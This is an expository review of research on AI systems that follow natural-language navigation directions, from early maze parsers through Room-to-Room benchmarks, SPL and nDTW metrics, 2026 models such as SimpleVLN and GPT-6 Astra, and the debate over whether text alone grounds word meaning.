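The learning method, SARSA, estimates the total reward the program can expect after taking an action. Suppose the estimate for an action is 2. The program takes it, earns a reward of 1, and estimates that the next action will lead to a further 3. The original estimate should have been about 4, so the method raises it part of the way there. This lets the program learn from each move without waiting for the end of the route.

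On new maps, SARSA had an F1 of 48.2 for visiting landmarks in the right order, compared with 32.2 for a baseline that always went to the nearest landmark. For passing landmarks on the correct side, SARSA scored 61.2 and the baseline 52.2. Branavan and colleagues' learning method scored between the two on both measures.

The weights show what the program learned about individual words. When an utterance contains "above", the program favours the north side of the landmark, but it also tends to move south. Vogel and Jurafsky suggested that people say "above" when the follower is already above the landmark. The program had trouble with "right", which speakers also use as filler, as in "right okay right go vertically up".

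The researchers had given the program a list of 16 spatial words to pay attention to, and it could recognise landmarks by their printed names. It still had to learn which directions go with words like "above" and "south".

### From words to a formula to steps

These programs connected single words to features of actions, so they could represent little of how the parts of an instruction fit together. *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (Artzi and Zettlemoyer, 2013) combined learning from outcomes with a full grammar and tested the result on the maze instructions Chen and Mooney had used.

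Their system turns "move forward twice to the chair" into this logical form, a type of meaning representation:

λa.move(a) ∧ dir(a, forward) ∧ len(a, 2) ∧ to(a, ιx.chair(x))

The expression describes any action a that is a move, goes forward, has a length of 2 and goes to the chair. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ι means "the", so ιx.chair(x) refers to one particular chair.

The system builds the formula with a combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), in which the entry for each word includes what the word can combine with:

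| Word | Combines with | Contributes |
|---|---|---|
| "move" | – | move(a) |
| "forward" | an action | dir(a, forward) |
| "twice" | an action | len(a, 2) |
| "to" | a noun phrase, then an action | to(a, …) |
| "the" | a noun | ιx |
| "chair" | – | chair(x) |

"The" combines with "chair" to give ιx.chair(x), and "to" combines with that to give the condition to(a, ιx.chair(x)). Each modifier then adds its condition to "move". The conditions are joined by "and", so the order of the modifiers doesn't change the meaning.

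A separate program, the executor, turns the formula into steps. It is deterministic, so the same formula and starting point always produce the same actions. It first finds the chair. If several are in view, it ranks them by how near they are and whether they are in front of the agent. If the chair is two squares straight ahead, the executor returns two steps forward, because len(a, 2) requires exactly two.

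Like MARCO, the executor can insert a few unstated actions before a stated one, such as turning towards a chair down a side hallway. When several sequences satisfy the formula, it takes a short one without unstated actions if it can. One, two or three steps would all satisfy "go forward", so the executor takes one.

During training, the system is given the sentence, the starting point and a validation function, but not the formula. The validation function returns 1 if a sequence of actions is acceptable and 0 if it is not. Artzi and Zettlemoyer tried one function that accepts only the exact sequence in the trace and another that accepts any sequence that ends on the right square, facing the right way.

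### Adding words to the lexicon

The system starts with a small lexicon and extends it as it works through the training sentences. For each sentence, it does the following:

1. It proposes new entries. It takes every phrase of up to four words and pairs it with every template, which is an existing entry with the concept left blank, filled in with every concept that fits.
2. It parses the sentence using the current lexicon and at most one new entry at a time, and executes the resulting formulas.
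3. It finds the highest-scoring parse whose actions pass the validation function, and keeps any new entry that this parse used.
4. It adjusts its weights so that parses with acceptable actions score higher than the others.

The system often proposes nearly 100,000 entries for one sentence, too many to parse with. It therefore starts with a rough pass in which one placeholder stands for all concepts of the same type, then fills in the actual concepts only for entries that do well in this pass.

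Suppose the system knows every word in "go to the couch" except "couch". The entry for "chair" provides a template for nouns, so the system can propose that "couch" means chair, sofa, lamp, corner and so on. It tries each meaning and keeps only those that take the agent to the right square. If the sofa is in a corner, it will keep "corner" too. A later sentence about a sofa somewhere else can expose the mistake, because the "corner" meaning then leads the agent to the wrong place and loses weight.

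The system learns cautiously because it allows only one new entry per parse, but each word it learns makes more sentences usable. Once it has an entry for "couch", it can try to learn an unknown verb from another sentence about a couch. However, the procedure never deletes an entry. In *Learning Compact Lexicons for CCG Semantic Parsing*, Artzi, Das and Petrov (2014) noted that existing methods add entries greedily, based on one example at a time, and proposed using statistics from the whole training set instead.

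### Why the final position was almost enough

| Training signal | Single sentences | Whole instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 65.28% | 31.93% |
| Final position and direction only | 64.25% | 30.90% |

These results are for mazes the system had not trained on. The best earlier scores were about 58% and 21%, so the largest improvement was on whole instructions. Artzi and Zettlemoyer achieved it with a simpler executor than MARCO's. Keeping only the end of the trace lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, which is less than the variation between runs.

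This is probably because the rest of the trace contained little further information. The researchers trained on single sentences, using Chen and Mooney's hand-made division of the routes, and the average sentence covered only about two actions. If the agent starts two squares from a chair and ends up beside it, facing the same way, it almost certainly took two steps forward. It could have taken a detour, but the executor is biased towards short sequences and would rarely generate one. The two validation functions therefore accept nearly the same actions.

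A full trace also does not resolve the main uncertainty, which is what the instruction means. Chen and Mooney had found that instructions with different meanings can produce the same trace, and therefore the same final position.

The result might not hold for feedback on a whole route. On a route with five sentences and ten actions, many more wrong interpretations could lead to the right place by accident, and a failure would not show which sentence the system had misunderstood.

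There is some sign that training with only final positions lowers accuracy, even with single sentences. Artzi and Zettlemoyer made a cleaned version of the data by keeping only instructions that people could carry out and pairing each with a correct trace. On test instructions from this set, the system followed 58.05% of whole instructions after training with traces and 54.63% after training with final positions. The gap was wider, at 51% to 44%, when they checked the formulas instead of the actions.

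### Using the world to interpret the words

In Chen and Mooney's system, the parser chose a plan before the agent tried to carry it out. Artzi and Zettlemoyer's system executes each possible formula while choosing among them, and accepts only those that the agent can carry out from where it is. In these mazes, people use "chair" for chairs, sofas and barstools. If the only seat in view is a sofa, the system rejects the reading in which "chair" means an actual chair and chooses the one in which it means a sofa.

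They measured how much this helped by switching off parts of the system, using the cleaned data and feedback on the final position:

| Version | Single sentences | Whole instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 81.98% | 59.32% |
| Without unstated actions | 77.70% | 38.46% |
| Without execution during parsing | 73.27% | 31.51% |

Both changes hurt performance on whole instructions far more than on single sentences. Only a small share of sentences require unstated actions, but 431 of the 501 cleaned instructions require at least one. Adding these actions probably also helps the system recover from its own mistakes in a whole instruction, where the agent starts each sentence wherever it finished the previous one. If it stopped one square short of a corner, it can still follow "at the corner turn left" as long as the executor can add the missing step.

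Scores are much higher on the cleaned data than on the original data, and Artzi and Zettlemoyer took this as a sign of how much errors in the data had held the system back. That is probably part of the reason, but the test was also easier. They had removed the bad instructions from the test set as well as the training set. They also chose the test instructions at random instead of reserving a maze for testing, so the system had probably trained in the mazes it was tested in.

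### What the system knew at the start

Artzi and Zettlemoyer described their supervision as weak, which was true of the training sentences. But they had also labelled 12 instructions by hand to give the system a starting lexicon of 141 entries, each with its grammatical role and meaning.

All the templates came from these entries, so the system could learn new words only for grammatical roles that already appeared in the labelled examples. It could learn that "couch" is a noun like "chair", but it could not discover a kind of word that the examples lacked. Chen's system had done badly with a writer it had not trained on, but Artzi and Zettlemoyer's system started with labelled examples of every writer's style, because the 12 instructions included two from each of the six writers.

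The researchers also fixed the concepts in advance. They decided that the world contains chairs, halls and junctions, that actions have directions and lengths, and that one thing can be in front of another, and they wrote the rules for choosing which chair "the chair" refers to.

Chen and Mooney's system had a similar inventory of concepts and no labelled English, but it needed full traces and relied on MARCO's more elaborate executor. Artzi and Zettlemoyer therefore replaced some kinds of help with others, including 12 labelled instructions. Labelling 12 instructions takes little work compared with labelling hundreds, so this was a good exchange in practice. But the term "weakly supervised" makes the result sound like stronger evidence than it is of how much language a learner can get from success and failure alone.

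### Commands to robots

Robotics researchers around the same time mostly gave their systems more of the answer. *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands to a Robot Control System* (Matuszek, Herbst and colleagues, 2012) paired each of 418 route instructions with a hand-written program for the robot. With these programs as training data, the parser could learn loops and counting, as in "Go until you reach a four-way intersection". On new sentences, its F1 for exactly reproducing the hand-written program was 71.8.

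Kollar, Tellex and colleagues (2010), in *Toward Understanding Natural Language Directions*, built a system for following directions through an office building, and gave it a different source of knowledge for each part of a sentence:

- For landmarks, it used the locations of 21 known types of object, together with labels from over a million photographs on Flickr. If "kitchen" and "microwave" often label the same photograph, a microwave suggests a kitchen.
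- For words like "past" and "through", it learned from example paths that people had drawn by hand.
- For verbs, the researchers set the meanings themselves. "Turn left", for instance, meant a turn of about 90 degrees.

The system's most probable route ended within 10 metres of the destination for 48% of the directions. The score rose to 59.3% when the researchers tried four starting directions and counted whichever route ended closest, but choosing that route requires knowing the destination. People succeeded 85% of the time. Most of the improvement over an earlier system that used only landmarks came from the simple hand-set verbs.

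Duvallet, Kollar and Stentz (2013), in *Imitation Learning for Natural Language Direction Following through Unknown Environments*, used demonstrations to train a system to follow directions without a map. During training, the system tries the directions itself, and the method works out what the demonstrator would have done at each place the system reaches, including places it reached by mistake. The system is therefore corrected at every step, which is much stronger feedback than being told only at the end whether it succeeded. The corrections also let it learn to turn back, which it could not learn from perfect routes. It followed 79% of the directions in a test set.

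In *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, Tellex, Kollar and colleagues (2011) built a model that interprets commands to a simulated forklift, such as "Put the pallet on the truck". The model follows the structure of the sentence. In that command, "on the truck" specifies where to put the pallet, but in "Go to the pallet on the truck" it specifies which pallet. The model estimates the probability that each phrase matches a given object, place or movement, and the robot looks for the combination of matches with the highest overall score.

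Word meanings in this model depend on measurements of the scene. For "on", a useful measurement is whether one object supports another, and the model learns how much weight to give that measurement when the word occurs. Artzi and Zettlemoyer's system learned to map the word "chair" to the symbol *chair*, but a person had to connect that symbol to actual chairs.

This required the researchers to divide the commands into phrases by hand and mark the object or place that each phrase referred to. Online judges thought the forklift had correctly carried out 47% of the test commands, compared with 28% for a version with random scores. They accepted 91% of the videos that the commands had originally described.

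The group later trained the same kind of model without marks on individual phrases (Tellex, Thaker and colleagues, 2013, *Learning perceptually grounded word meanings from unaligned parallel data*). The model received a reward of +1 if it chose the right action for the whole command and −1 if it did not.

Suppose the command is "Go to the tire pallet", and the scene contains a pallet of tires and a pallet of boxes. The model might drive to the tires despite mapping "the tire pallet" to the boxes, and it would still receive a reward of +1. But a model that regularly confuses the two will often drive to the wrong one, so over many commands the reward also favours the right meaning for the noun.

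| Training signal | Correct actions | Correct objects for noun phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the action was right | 57% | 66% |
| Marked referents for every phrase | 56% | 79% |
| Randomly assigned referents | 56% | 38% |

With only 93 test commands, the difference between 57% and 56% is about one command. The researchers thought the fully annotated version did no better on actions because it had too few examples of wrong actions. All these scores used sentence structures that people had annotated. With an automatic parser instead, the version trained on reward scored 48% for actions and 54% for objects.

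The model learned something about nouns from the reward, although nobody told it what any noun referred to. The action scores don't show this, because a version with random referents did just as well. That version could often choose a sensible action from the verb, and the action then determined the object. When the researchers tested noun phrases on their own, the version trained on reward found the right object 67% of the time, compared with 28% for the version with random referents, which is about chance.

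## How do neural networks and general-purpose models follow directions?

The maze systems needed a formal language and an executor, and people had to design both. In the mid-2010s, researchers began training single neural networks that turn words into actions without either.

### From words straight to actions

Mei, Bansal and Walter (2015), in *Listen, Attend, and Walk*, treated following directions as a kind of translation from a sentence to a sequence of actions. They trained their model's three parts together.

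The encoder goes through the sentence in both directions and gives each word a vector that also reflects the words around it. This helps the model distinguish "turn right before" from "turn right after".

The aligner works out which words matter for the next action. It gives each word j a score β at step t, based on the word, its context and what the model has done so far, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

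weight of word j at step t = exp(β_tj) / Σₖ exp(β_tk)

Suppose the instruction is "turn left at the easel". If "left" scores 2, "easel" scores 1 and the other three words score 0, "left" gets a weight of 0.56, "easel" 0.21 and each of the others 0.08. The aligner then averages the words' vectors using these weights. Researchers call this method attention. As the agent moves, the weights can shift to other parts of the sentence.

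The decoder combines this average with a list of what is visible ahead, to the left and to the right, and gives each possible action a probability. Training uses the same kind of logarithmic penalty as CVCL and penalises the model for giving a low probability to the action the human follower took.

Mei and colleagues trained the model on two mazes and tested it on the third. It followed 69.98% of single sentences and 26.07% of whole instructions. Some earlier researchers had used the test maze to decide when to stop training, which gives a system a slight advantage. When Mei and colleagues did the same, the scores rose to 71.05% and 30.34%. Both single-sentence scores beat the previous best of 65.28%, but a grammar-based system still did best on whole instructions, with 35.44%.

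Attention mattered less than the encoder. When the model weighted all the words equally, it still followed 68.05% of single sentences. Without the encoder, it followed only 61.63%, and its score on whole instructions fell to 16.67%.

The model started with no English vocabulary, grammar or labelled examples of meanings, and no hand-written executor to fill in missing steps. In these respects it had less help than any of the earlier systems, but it still relied on full traces, routes divided by hand and mazes described in symbols.

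Removing the formal language also made it harder to check what a system had learned. Anyone could look up "sofa" in Chen and Mooney's lexicon and see whether the entry was right. A neural network spreads what it has learned about "sofa" over thousands of numbers, so researchers mostly judge the network by where it ends up after following directions.

### Photographs of real buildings

In *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) replaced the symbols with photographs. Their data set, Room-to-Room, uses 10,800 panoramic views from 90 real buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. More than 400 online workers wrote 21,567 instructions for 7,189 routes, which average 10 metres. One instruction ends "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall". The instructions average 29 words and use a vocabulary of about 3,100 words.

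The agent moves by jumping from one panorama to a neighbouring one, about 2.25 metres away on average. It succeeds if it chooses to stop less than 3 metres from the goal, so passing the goal without stopping does not count.

The first model for this task resembles Mei and colleagues' network, but its input is a photograph instead of a list of symbols. An image network already trained to classify labelled photographs turns each view into a vector. Anderson and colleagues trained the model in two ways. In one, it always followed the correct route. In the other, it followed its own choices and received a correction at every step, as Duvallet, Kollar and Stentz's system had.

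| Success rate | Buildings used in training | New buildings (validation) | New buildings (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction, then five moves forward | 15.9% | 16.3% | 13.2% |
| Model trained on correct routes | 27.1% | 19.6% | not tested |
| Model trained on its own choices | 38.6% | 21.8% | 20.4% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 86.4% |

In buildings where it had trained, the better model scored more than twice as high as an agent that ignored the instructions. In new buildings, it was ahead by only five to seven percentage points. Further training kept improving results in the familiar buildings but barely improved them in new ones.

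Anderson and colleagues suggested that the links the model had learned between words and images might be specific to the training buildings. This is plausible because the model had trained in only 61 buildings. In Room-to-Room, the model has to recognise a different sofa in different light when it is tested, whereas MacMahon's mazes used the same symbol for a sofa in training and testing.

### Small steps instead of jumps

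Jumping between panoramas still gives the agent a lot of help. TheVLN routes it can walk are worked out in advance, it never bumps into obstacles, and it always has its exact position. Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, removed this help by moving the task into three-dimensional reconstructions of the same buildings, where the agent can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stop. Researchers call this version R2R-CE, for "continuous environments".

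The routes now take about 56 actions instead of four to six jumps. The instruction "Turn left, and enter the hallway" is also harder to follow, because one turn may not be enough and the agent has to keep turning until it sees the hallway. About 23% of the original routes could not be used, mostly because the reconstructions had holes or someone had moved furniture between photographs.

An agent that picked a random direction and walked forward succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 16% for a similar agent in the original version. Krantz and colleagues' best model, which used a camera that also measured depth, reached 32% in new buildings. A simpler version of the model scored 20% with instructions and 17% without them, so the scores alone are weak evidence of how much language these early models had learned.

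They also converted their best model's routes back into jumps and entered them in the original test. The model succeeded 24% of the time, while models designed for jumping succeeded up to 51% of the time. Some of that gap comes from the conversion and from routes that the continuous model could not complete, but much of it is probably because the ready-made network of paths helped the jumping models.

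### Three ways to score a route

The success rate is the share of routes on which the agent stops close enough to the goal, usually within 3 metres. It doesn't measure how the agent got there, so a route counts as a success even if the agent searches the whole building before stopping in the right place.

To correct for this, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed SPL, or success weighted by path length:

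SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of routes. Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds on route i and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary gets 0.5 for that route.

Neither measure checks whether the agent went the way the instruction described. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, introduced nDTW (normalised dynamic time warping) for this purpose. It pairs the points along the agent's path with the points along the reference path, in order, and finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. One point can pair with several, but the two starting points must pair with each other, and so must the two end points. If this total is D and the reference path has n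 points, then:

nDTW = exp(−D / (n × 3 metres))

Identical paths score 1, and the score approaches 0 as they move apart.

Suppose a square block of rooms has 6-metre sides, and the instruction describes a 12-metre route up the left side and along the top to the far corner. The route along the bottom and up the right side is just as long. The table gives the scores for four attempts, calculated using points 3 metres apart and straight-line distances between them.

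| What the agent does | Distance | Success | SPL | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the described route | 12 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goes round the other side | 12 m | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Walks 6 m the wrong way, returns, then follows the route | 24 m | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Follows the route but stops halfway | 6 m | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Average | – | 75% | 0.625 | 0.58 |

For the agent that goes round the other side, the distances between paired points are 0, 4.2, 8.5, 4.2 and 0 metres. They add up to about 17, so its nDTW is exp(−17/15), or 0.32. This agent has perfect scores for success and SPL, although it didn't follow the described route. The agent that stopped halfway has a higher nDTW than two of the agents that succeeded, so nDTW can't replace the other measures either.

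Ilharco and colleagues asked nine people to rank paths by which they would prefer a robot to take if it were told to follow a given route. nDTW matched these rankings better than other measures of path similarity did. A version of nDTW that scores failed routes as zero matched them better than success rate or SPL did.

### More routes and more pictures

Room-to-Room has many instructions for a navigation data set, but far too few to cover everything people might mention in a building. Researchers found two main ways to get more training data.

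One way to get more training data is to generate instructions. *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2018) trains a "speaker" model on human-written examples to describe routes. The speaker then generates instructions for new routes through the training buildings. A "follower" model trains on these together with the original data, then on the original data alone. At test time, the speaker can also score how well each candidate route fits the instruction.

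Generated examples add routes but no new buildings, and the follower can learn the speaker's mistakes, much as the football parsers trained on their own errors. When Krantz and colleagues added about 150,000 generated examples to their attention-based model's training data, its SPL in new buildings fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The examples helped only when combined with other methods.

Navigators learn more from generated instructions when those instructions are better. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (2024) describes a system in which an instruction writer and a navigator repeatedly improve each other's training data. The system was the first to pass the human SPL of 0.76 on Room-to-Room. It was tested on the original version, in which the navigator jumps between panoramas, so the result does not show that it could walk through a building as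 well as a person.

The other approach is to learn from pictures unrelated to navigation. *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web* (2020) presents a model that first trains on captioned images from the internet and then learns to choose the best of up to 30 candidate routes for an instruction. The web has many captioned pictures of objects, such as moose antlers, that may never appear in the 61 buildings available for navigation training.

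*Room-Across-Room* (2020) added more detailed data. It contains 126,000 spoken instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu, and it records the position and direction of the speaker's virtual camera throughout, so a model can learn what the speaker was looking at while saying each phrase. Yu, Ballard and Aslin had used the same kind of information for word learning, and it provides considerably stronger supervision than a route alone.

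Models can also lose their place in a long instruction. If a model matches the whole text with each possible move, a "turn left" it has already carried out can make it turn left again. In *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem with a model that compares the route so far with the instruction and gives less weight to the parts the agent seems to have completed. The model learns to do this from the correct moves alone, without labels for which parts are complete.

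### Trained systems in 2026

Most leading systems now start with a general-purpose model already trained on huge collections of text and images, then train it to navigate. The usual test is the R2R-CE validation set for unseen environments, which has 1,839 instructions in 11 buildings.

In mid-2026, Qwen-RobotNav, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 72.1% on this test with a view in all directions and 65.7% with a single camera. Hong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLN*, have since reported 76.7% with a single camera.

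| System | Input | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krantz and colleagues' best model (2020) | One camera with depth | 32% | 0.30 |
| Qwen-RobotNav | One camera | 65.7% | 0.60 |
| Qwen-RobotNav | All-round view | 72.1% | 0.67 |
| SimpleVLN before reinforcement learning | One camera | 69.2% | 0.61 |
| SimpleVLN | One camera | 76.7% | 0.73 |

In 2018, the researchers who proposed SPL expected 0.5 to be a good score in an unfamiliar and reasonably complex building.

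SimpleVLN trains in three stages. It first imitates correct routes. It then trains on a mixture of those routes and its own attempts, but the correct route replaces any attempt that strays too far. The last stage is reinforcement learning, where it gets a reward of 1 for stopping within 3 metres of the goal and 0 otherwise. For this stage, another model writes instructions for new routes through the training buildings.

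The last stage raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points, so feedback on success alone can improve a navigation model. But this model already succeeded 69.2% of the time before that stage. A model that hardly ever reached the goal would almost always get a reward of 0 and have little to learn from. This one had first learned from stronger signals, as Artzi and Zettlemoyer's had from 12 labelled instructions.

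Hong and colleagues also reached 80.1% on the continuous version of Room-Across-Room. These scores can't be compared directly with the human score of 86.4%, which comes from the version with jumps.

Deciding when to stop remains a large part of the problem. Researchers measure this with the oracle success rate, which counts a route as successful if the agent comes within 3 metres of the goal at any point. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), a large gap between this and the ordinary success rate indicates that an agent has trouble learning when to stop. In *AlphaNav*, Ul Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small model that trains on one consumer graphics card. Its success rate rose from 53.6% to 72.5% when they gave it perfect information about when to stop.

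### A general-purpose model with a camera

General-purpose models can also follow directions without further training. Early systems added hand-designed procedures for planning and memory, and did poorly. One that used GPT-4 succeeded on 19% of a set of 100 R2R-CE routes. A later system using GPT-5.5 succeeded on 55%.

In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed most of this support. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the instruction and two tools, one that returned the current camera view and one that carried out a list of small movements. The model had no map and no information about depth or its own position. It had to decide when to look, where to go and when to stop, with a limit of 500 actions and 40 minutes.

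On the same 100 routes, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 75.7% of the time with medium reasoning and 81.3% with the highest setting, averaged over three runs at each setting. SPL was 0.66 and 0.72, respectively.

The higher score is above SimpleVLN's 76.7%, but this does not establish that GPT-6 Astra is the better navigator. The trained systems attempted all 1,839 instructions in the test, while GPT-6 Astra attempted only 100 of them. With so few routes, the choice of sample could by chance shift the score by about eight percentage points in either direction. The result is still remarkable because nobody had adapted the model to the task.

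The routes also suggest that GPT-6 Astra was usually following the words rather than just searching for the destination. Among successful attempts at the higher setting, the median nDTW was about 0.9 in every run. On one route, the instruction led from a kitchen through a small living area to a bedroom on the left. GPT-6 Astra entered a different bedroom, detected that the sequence of rooms was wrong, went back to the kitchen and found the correct bedroom. That attempt counts as a success, but the detour reduced its nDTW to only 0.28.

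It succeeded 95.2% of the time on 14 routes where the instruction picked out a place by its order, such as "the second room". On 13 routes where the instruction gave a position relative to a landmark, such as "behind" or "to the left of", it succeeded 74.4% of the time. The sets are small and the routes differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that spatial relations are harder.

When GPT-6 Astra failed, it often ended far from the goal. In each run at the higher setting, 10 to 13 attempts ended at least 5 metres away. One instruction described a living area with a fireplace and two white sofas. The model stopped at a fireplace with pale seating, 14.5 metres from the right place, and reported that it had arrived. It got the same route right in the other two runs. In another case, it moved forward eight times without any change in the picture and eventually ran out of actions 35.4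 metres from the goal.

Across six runs, 62 of the 100 routes succeeded every time, 8 failed every time, and 30 had mixed outcomes. More reasoning solved some routes that had always failed at the medium setting, but it also caused failures on three that had always succeeded. For a home robot, this inconsistency could matter as much as the average success rate.

Dai and colleagues call their test zero-shot in the sense that they did not train the model to navigate. Without access to the model's training data, they could not rule out that it contained navigation examples. This is a real possibility because Room-to-Room has been public since 2017.

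### Where do the word meanings come from?

The earlier systems learned words like "ball" and "sofa" from the toys and routes in their training data. GPT-6 Astra could already use such words before it was placed in these buildings, and it could have learned them from text, images, or both.

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that text alone cannot supply meaning. They distinguished the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they defined as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. Those intentions are usually about things outside language. A system that has only the form has no access to those intentions, so in their view it cannot learn meaning.

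Bender and Koller illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one person. It handles small talk well, but then the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all they have. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not give useful help, because it has no idea what the words refer to.

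Contrary to this prediction, language models trained on text soon began to give sensible answers to requests of this kind, perhaps because they learn from far more text than two people's messages. But the argument about meaning does not depend on the prediction. Someone who accepts the argument can reply that the model has learned what people write about bears and sticks but still has no connection to either.

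In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick tested how much help a model that has learned only from text needs to connect its words to something else. They used models including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and represented a simple world as a grid of numbers with one square marked. After a few examples linking grids to words, the model had to name the position of the marked square in a new grid. They ran a similar test with colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue.

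The smaller models struggled, but the largest one could often use words that the examples had not covered. For instance, after examples of "left", it could apply "right" correctly. This suggests that the model had learned from text how directions and colours relate to one another, rather than treating the words as unrelated labels. Examples of what a few words referred to could then help it work out the rest.

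The researchers also rotated the worlds to check that the model was not just repeating associations from its training text. Each word now matched a different direction, but the words kept their relations to one another. The largest model could still learn the new arrangement from examples. It did worse when the researchers assigned the words at random, which destroyed those relations.

This fits well with Harnad's view that only some words need a direct connection to the world. It contradicts Bender and Koller less than it may seem to, because the examples in the prompt gave the model information beyond ordinary text. So the disagreement is partly about how much of this information a model needs, and Patel and Pavlick's answer is very little. However, their "world" consisted of numbers typed into a prompt. Web pages often list colour names beside the corresponding numbers, and finding "left"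 in a grid is much easier than finding the door on the left in a photograph.

Later work suggests that text teaches some parts of meaning better than others. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025). The models agreed with people most on properties such as how emotional a word is, less on sensory properties, and least on how much a word involves movements of the body. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual properties. Ratings are an indirect measure, though, since a model could rate "kick" oddly and still use it correctly.

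For navigation, Hong and colleagues' results give some evidence that much of the ability comes from the models' general training. They put three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, through their navigation training without the final reinforcement learning. Success rose from 59.1% with the oldest model to 64.2% and then 69.2% with the newest. The newer models must have started with some useful advantage, which could have been better vision, language or reasoning.

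For a similar reason, GPT-6 Astra's success does not settle the dispute over text. A model that can interpret camera images has trained on images, and captions and other text that accompany pictures are the kind of extra information that Bender and Koller allowed might teach a system some meaning. They could accept that the model has learned what "fireplace" refers to and credit the pictures. Somebody who thinks models learn meaning mostly from text could say that training on pictures only attached labels to concepts the model already had. Both accounts predict that the model will find the fireplace.

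Giving a text-only model written descriptions of each view, as some earlier navigation systems did, does not resolve this either, because the program that recognises the fireplace and supplies the word has learned from pictures. A better test would start with a model trained only on text, connect it to a camera, and measure how its navigation improves with the number of word-picture pairs it receives. If a few hundred pairs were enough for thousands of words, most of the structure must have come from text. The answer may also differ from word to word. A model could plausibly learn "second" and "until" from text, while learning a word like "archway" depends much more on having seen one.

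## Does reaching the right place show that the words were understood?

Suppose an agent receives the instruction "go to the chair", takes two steps and stops beside a chair. It may have connected the word "chair" to chairs, or it may have learned that "go" usually means two steps, or that routes in this building usually follow this hallway. Its success rate would be the same in all three cases.

Chen and Mooney noted that landmarks plans in their maze system always lead to the right place but do not match the instructions, because they include everything visible along the route.

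Their parsers had a similar problem. The parser they trained on hand-written plans had an F1 score 17 points higher than the one trained on basic plans, but its success rate at following single sentences was only about one percentage point higher. The two would have seemed to interpret English about equally well if judged only by success rate.

### Wrong formulas, right actions

Artzi and Zettlemoyer could measure this gap because their system wrote a formula for each sentence. After training on final positions, it correctly carried out 77.6% of the single sentences in their cleaned test set. They wrote the correct formulas by hand for 105 of the test sentences, and the system matched only 44% of them exactly. If those sentences were typical, the system used a different formula from the correct one in at least two in five of its successes.

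Part of this gap is harmless. A formula counts as wrong if any part differs, and instructions often give the same information twice. "Move forward twice to the chair" gives both the distance and the stopping point. If the chair is two steps away, a system can leave out either condition and still stop in the right place. Artzi and Zettlemoyer attributed the gap to this redundancy and to the complexity of their formulas.

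Other errors are harmless only because of how the maze happens to be laid out. A system that has learned "couch" as "corner" will succeed as long as the couches stand in corners. The published scores don't separate these errors from the truly harmless ones. Researchers could, for example, execute each wrong formula in many other mazes and count how often it leads to the same place as the right one.

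### Taking away the words or the pictures

Most neural networks produce no formula to check, so researchers alter the input and see how the behaviour changes. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, retrained the first Room-to-Room model with the instructions, the photographs or both replaced by zeros. Every version still received its previous action and a list of available moves, so it could detect when a wall blocked the way.

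| Input | New buildings, trained on correct routes | New buildings, trained on its own choices | Training buildings, trained on its own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and photographs | 19.6% | 21.8% | 38.6% |
| Instructions only | 22.1% | 13.9% | 15.4% |
| Photographs only | 16.6% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

The model trained on correct routes did slightly better in new buildings when it was not given photographs. Even the version given neither photographs nor instructions succeeded 17.1% of the time, because the routes have regular shapes. For example, a left turn rarely comes immediately after a right turn, and a model that moves forward an average number of times will sometimes end up near the goal.

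Training the full model on its own choices gave it a clear lead in new buildings, which is evidence that it had learned to use words and pictures together. In the training buildings, however, the version without instructions succeeded 30.6% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the full model. A model may therefore score well in a familiar building while making little use of the words.

In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) altered the test instructions without changing the trained models. They masked every noun in one test and direction words such as "left" and "stop" in another. Masking any words makes an instruction harder to follow, so they also masked the same number of words at random for comparison.

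PREVALENT, one of the stronger models, normally succeeded on 57.1% of Room-to-Room routes. Masking the nouns reduced its success rate by a fifth, to about 46%, while masking random words reduced it by 8%. Masking direction words reduced it by 11%, compared with 3% for the corresponding random masking. All four Room-to-Room models in the study lost more from masking nouns or direction words than from masking random words, so they were using both. But PREVALENT still completed nearly half the routes when the instructions named no objects or rooms.

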